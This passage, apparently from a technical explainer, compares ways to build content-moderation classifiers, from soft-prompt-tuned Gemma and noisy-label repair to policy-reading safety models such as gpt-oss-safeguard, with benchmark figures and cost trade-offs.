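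A classifier that flags every comment gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the comments are hateful, and 0.61 under the original labels. Google's F1 of 0.80 is 13 points above the 0.67 baseline. The gap is smaller if many comments are exactly at the median, because more than half would then count as hateful.

The F1 scores also differ in kind. Google's is for the hateful comments alone. Mollas and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless comments, and the numbers in Rajput and colleagues are consistent only if theirs is a macro F1 too. Their other scores imply that the leading network caught about 76% of hateful comments and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones. Its F1 for hateful comments alone was then about 0.77, and would be about 0.79 on a test set that was half hateful.

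So the fairest comparison is roughly 0.80 for Gemma against 0.79 for the leader. This is still inexact, because the extra comments that Google counts as hateful are ones the workers disagreed about, which are probably harder to classify. If so, Gemma's score is a little more impressive.

Google's test set is too small to settle a difference of one point. Rajput and colleagues split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every comment (tenfold cross-validation). Google tested on one random split of 198 comments. By a rough calculation, a classifier whose true F1 is 0.80 could easily score anywhere from 0.74 to 0.86 on a sample of that size.

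A tie would still be a good result for Gemma, because each of the leader's training runs used about 900 comments, more than four times as many. With 800 comments, a similar number, Gemma's F1 is about five points higher than the leader's adjusted score. Gemma was probably better, though a single split leaves some doubt. As in the 2023 paper, a much larger model beat much smaller ones, and the result doesn't show how well soft prompts work.

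### What to change before using it

The tutorial is a demonstration. To enforce a different rule, a developer has to replace its comments and adapt its instruction and label words. The instruction should name the rule, and the label words should fit it. Each label word has to be a single token in Gemma's vocabulary, or the code stops with an error.

The code also limits each input to 128 tokens, including the instruction. In training, the label comes last, so a long comment can push it past the limit, and the model then learns nothing from that label. A forum with long posts would need to raise the limit.

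The test data matters more, because ETHOS has far more hate speech than almost any real forum. Suppose the 800-comment classifier catches 84% of hateful comments and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which would give an F1 of 0.84 on an evenly split test set. On a forum where 50 comments in 1,000 are hateful, it would catch 42 of them and raise 152 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.22 and its F1 would be 0.34.

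Mollas and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a simple word-count classifier on a balanced part of ETHOS and tested it on about 25,000 tweets, 6% of them hate speech. Its accuracy fell from 68% on ETHOS comments to 44% on the tweets, where its F1 for hate speech was only 0.20. The base rate was not the only cause, because the tweets also came from a different website and were labelled by different people. Gemma would probably cope better, but its ETHOS score can't be used to predict how well. To measure that, a developer needs a random sample of their own traffic, labelled under their own policy.

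The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged comments, and it can be lower if a moderator reviews them all than if a system deletes them automatically. The developer should choose the threshold on one part of that sample and measure the result on another. The tutorial does not split its data this way when choosing the number of epochs.

Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention groups who are often targets of abuse. Google warned about this in the toolkit in 2024 and gave an early version of Perspective as an example. The ShieldGemma team swapped identity terms in its training texts, such as one religion for another, and had people check the results. A developer can swap identity terms in test comments and see whether the scores change.

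## When are a few hundred labelled examples enough?

A few hundred examples are most likely to be enough when the labels are accurate, the examples include borderline cases and the model is large. Five examples are too few, and on a small model even several hundred expert labels can make almost no difference. Developers can instead use a policy-reading classifier, which takes the text of the policy along with each input and needs no training examples from them. It is easier to revise than an agile classifier but usually slower, and either can be more accurate, depending on the task.

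### Wrong labels

In a set of 80 examples, a single wrong label is more than 1% of the training data. In another paper, *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023), Mozes and colleagues tested how much wrong labels matter. They tuned soft prompts on 1,000 messages from the standard chat set and, separately, on 1,000 from the adversarial set, with equal numbers of offensive and harmless messages in each. They then flipped 30% of the labels at random and tuned again.

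The paper reports average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each violation in the classifier's ranking from most to least suspicious text. If the only three violations rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. Unlike ROC-AUC, this score depends on the base rate. One test message in ten is offensive, so a random ranking would score about 0.10.

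| Model | Chat set | Correct labels | 30% flipped | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base (220 million parameters) | standard | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| T5 Base | adversarial | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| T5 XXL (11 billion) | standard | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| T5 XXL | adversarial | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| PaLM 62B | standard | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| PaLM 62B | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

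Even T5 Base did well with correct labels, so the main benefit of a large model on this data was that it tolerated wrong labels better. PaLM 62B had probably learned what people find offensive from its pretraining text, so it depended less on the examples. If so, wrong labels would do more damage when the classifier has to learn an unusual rule that pretraining doesn't cover.

The repair starts from the classifier's mistakes on 500 correctly labelled validation messages. For each mistake, a program calculates the gradient, which describes how tuning on that message would change the numbers in the soft prompt. It then finds the three training examples with the most similar gradients, since these probably contributed most to the mistake. The program flips the labels of the 20 training examples that come up most often, tunes a new soft prompt and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all. This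 is practical because a soft prompt has few numbers, whereas comparing gradients for all 11 billion parameters of T5 XXL would take far too much memory.

The method also revealed doubtful labels in the original data. One classifier wrongly flagged a message from someone who said they bathed once a month, and the program traced the error to a training message, labelled offensive, in which a plumber calls the job dirty.

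In its best round, the repair recovered between half and three-fifths of the lost average precision. It found 38% to 53% of the wrong labels, compared with about 20% for picking examples at random, but it also flipped some correct ones. A moderator who reviewed the 20 suspect labels in each round could prevent those errors.

The repair needs a clean validation set, but a set of 300 messages worked about as well as one of 500. A forum with only 80 training examples would do better to check all 80 by hand. Real labelling errors are also less random than the ones in this experiment. A moderator who misreads the policy makes the same mistake every time, and a classifier can learn that mistake as if it were the rule.

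### How many examples?

Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, studied the case where a platform adds a rule and has only five examples of it. They fine-tuned PaLM 62B on four existing rules, then gave it five random examples of a fifth. They repeated this with each rule as the new one, on two datasets. In one dataset, the model rates actions from very bad to very good, and the "rules" are moral themes such as fairness and loyalty. The other has Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful.

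On the moral judgements, prompt tuning with five examples raised F1 by less than one point for every rule, to an average of 0.23. On the Wikipedia comments, it raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.73 to 0.77. The researchers then added 100 labelled examples from the existing rules, choosing the ones that shared the most words with the five new examples. This raised the average F1 on the moral judgements to 0.37 and the average ROC-AUC on the Wikipedia comments to 0.89. On the moral judgements, 100 randomly chosen examples hardly helped, so the gain came from choosing similar examples. The average F1 of 0.37 is still well below the 0.53 of a classifier trained on plenty of data from all five moral themes.

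Borrowing examples also made the result depend less on which five the platform had. For the rule about harm, prompt tuning scored 0.32 with five random examples but only 0.09 with the five that most resembled examples of other rules. Adding 100 borrowed examples raised that worst-case score to 0.33.

A platform can do this only if it already has labelled data for related rules. The method did work for threats, which overlap little with the other four labels, but a shop whose first rule bans medical advice has no labelled data from other rules to use.

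Earlier work by He and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on a small model. Balashankar and colleagues made the same comparison on PaLM 62B, using the same 105 examples for both methods. Prompt tuning averaged 0.37 on the moral judgements and 0.89 on the Wikipedia comments, while full fine-tuning averaged 0.31 and 0.82. This is good evidence that freezing the model's weights helps when there are about 100 examples.

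Adding more labels eventually stops improving a classifier. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to spot harmful chatbot prompts and responses. The model's performance levelled off at around 2,000 examples, and using 20,000 brought no significant improvement.

### Which examples, and on which model?

Mozes and colleagues drew their examples at random from each class. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google Ads picks examples deliberately. A language model first labels a large pool of ads using a description of a violation, such as clickbait. A program then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labelled clickbait and those labelled harmless. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the model probably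 can't distinguish the two reliably. The program picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels from these overlaps and sends them to experts.

Some of the experts' labels go into tuning the model and the rest into testing it. The tuned model then labels the pool again. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves. The process also reduces the work of finding violations. Under 1% of ads are clickbait, but about 40% of the examples in the final sets were violations.

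Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of ads on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller flags 10% of ads and they agree on 90%. By chance they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

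The experiment compared training on 250 to 450 expert labels with training on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. For a 3.25-billion-parameter model, switching to the expert labels raised agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, kappa went from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task and stayed at 0.13 on the harder one. The experts' agreement with each other was much higher, at 0.81 and 0.78. The test ads came from the same selection of borderline cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ads.

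It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the ads well, because the expert sets also had better labels and a far higher share of violations (40% against 5%). The crowdworkers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Google reports no run with randomly chosen ads and expert labels, which would have separated these causes. Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa with each other is above 0.8. A forum with two moderators could check on its own data whether they reach that level.

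The experts judged about 400 to 650 ads per task, including those used for testing. The training data shrank by a factor of 200 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, and Google gives no scores for them.

The 1.8-billion-parameter result is a warning for anyone tuning a small model, but it is not a general rule. The Gemma tutorial's model is about the same size, and it got better at classifying hate speech with more labelled examples. The ad tasks may have been too hard for so small a model.

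### Classifiers that read the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released two safety classifiers with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons in words before giving its verdict. OpenAI recommends these models for new or changing harms and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier, the same situations agile classifiers were meant for.

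A model that accepts a policy as input may still not follow it closely. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested five existing classifiers on a financial services policy that differed from the ones in their training. Four of the five did worse than the general-purpose models they were built on. ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 0.70, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.80 with the same policy. Meta's Llama Guard 8B scored 0.65, against 0.81 for its underlying model. On a test of more familiar harms, ShieldGemma 9B and Gemma 2 9B both scored 0.84. Safety training had apparently taught the classifiers to recognise particular violations and to rely less on the policy they were given.

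As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training, which keeps changing the policy during training. For some examples, a program randomly deletes one to five of the policy's categories. For others, a language model rewrites the policy so that a harmless text breaks it, and the label changes to match. The training data then includes the same text with opposite labels under different policies, so the classifier can get both right only by using the policies.

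On the financial policy, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.54 untuned, 0.71 after ordinary training and 0.83 after Augmented Policy Training. The model needed both kinds of change. With rewritten policies alone, it flagged everything, probably because the rewriting only turned harmless texts into violations. A model with 2 billion parameters benefited less, scoring 0.81 untuned, 0.75 after ordinary training and 0.80 after Augmented Policy Training. The 1-billion-parameter model was also poor at naming which rule a text broke, with an F1 of 0.39.

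Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used a related idea in *CoPE*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on contradictory examples so that it could not just memorise one policy. They report that the model matches or beats much larger models in seven areas of harm. Both lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that released the model.

Reasoning before each verdict takes time, and it doesn't always help. *AdaGuard: Enhancing Safety and Policy Compliance with Reasoning-Enabled LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained at the bank Capital One to decide for each policy whether to reason. The table gives F1 on policies that were not in the model's training data, and the average time per input across all the tests, measured on four A100 data-centre chips.

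| Classifier | F1 | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, never reasons | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, decides for itself | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, always reasons | 0.88 | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 0.87 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 0.78 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, no safety tuning | 0.89 | 3.9 |

A general-purpose model got the best score, which fits what Liu and colleagues found. AdaGuard's advantage is its size. The test policies came from the same synthetic process as AdaGuard's training data, so it may do worse on policies that companies have written.

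### Synthetic examples of one policy

A developer can also have a language model write the training examples. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) does this with a description of the policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled samples. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, lists ways cases can differ, then writes borderline examples and labels each one. Another copy of the model argues for the label, and two more act as judges. If the judges don't both accept the label within two rounds, the first copy revises the example, or discards it if it keeps failing. Mazza and Levi generate 1,000 examples per policy this way and use them to tune small Qwen models with LoRA.

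They tested this on four policies. The first tells a customer-service bot how to respond when a user repeats a message three times, and the second forbids disclosing employees' GPS locations. The third is used to check whether an AI assistant's plan follows its instructions, and the fourth to detect health advice. The table shows accuracy on the human-curated tests.

| Classifier | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
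|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen, 3 billion | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Tuned Qwen, 14 billion | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 20-billion-parameter policy reader on three tests and tied on the fourth. The tests have only 112 to 200 items each, so its leads were three to eight items. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the smaller model's training examples, did better than it on everything except health advice. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, a company in this business, and they built parts of the tests.

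Checking the labels by debate raised accuracy on human-curated data from 0.58 to 0.85 in one comparison. When a single model reviewed its own examples, accuracy was 0.53. The debate can only show that copies of GPT-5-mini agree about what the policy means, so the developer still has to label some real texts to find out whether the classifier enforces the intended rule.

### Accuracy, revision, speed and cost

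A labelled set helps most when the policy's wording leaves out part of what the moderators mean. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many labels a trained classifier needs to overtake Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options written by the user and needs no training examples. On hate speech, DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels. On one set of user requests sorted by purpose, DeBERTa needed 2,500 to 5,000 labels, and on another it never clearly overtook Jev. The name of a category like "lost bank card" makes it obvious which requests belong there, while annotators have their own standards for what counts as hateful. Jev was given only short option names, though, and a classifier given a detailed hate-speech policy might be harder to beat.

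A larger trained model needed fewer labels. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned with a form of LoRA needed at most 100 labels to outperform Jev on two of the five datasets and at most 2,500 to outperform it on all five, though its lead on one was marginal. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its models, which classify content by reading a written policy.

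Classifiers that read a written policy are easier to revise. When a moderator edits a sentence, the new rule applies to the next comment. An agile classifier needs new labels, or a new set of synthetic examples that the developer has to generate and check, and then a training run of between twenty minutes and a few hours. Moderators can also read and debate a written policy, which they can't do with a soft prompt. But small changes in wording can change how a model classifies a text, so a revised policy needs testing on labelled texts, as a retrained classifier does.

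Agile classifiers are faster than policy-reading models of similar size because they don't have to read a long policy with every comment and they answer with a single word. The gap is not always large. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that their policy-reading model takes under 200 milliseconds per text on one A100. Reasoning is what requires a lot of computing power. In some product launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

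OpenAI limits that cost by using both kinds of classifier. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant texts, and a policy-reading model examines only those. An agile classifier with a low threshold could do this filtering for a forum. It would raise many false alarms, but the slower model would check them, and the forum would need only enough labels to ensure that the agile classifier missed few violations.
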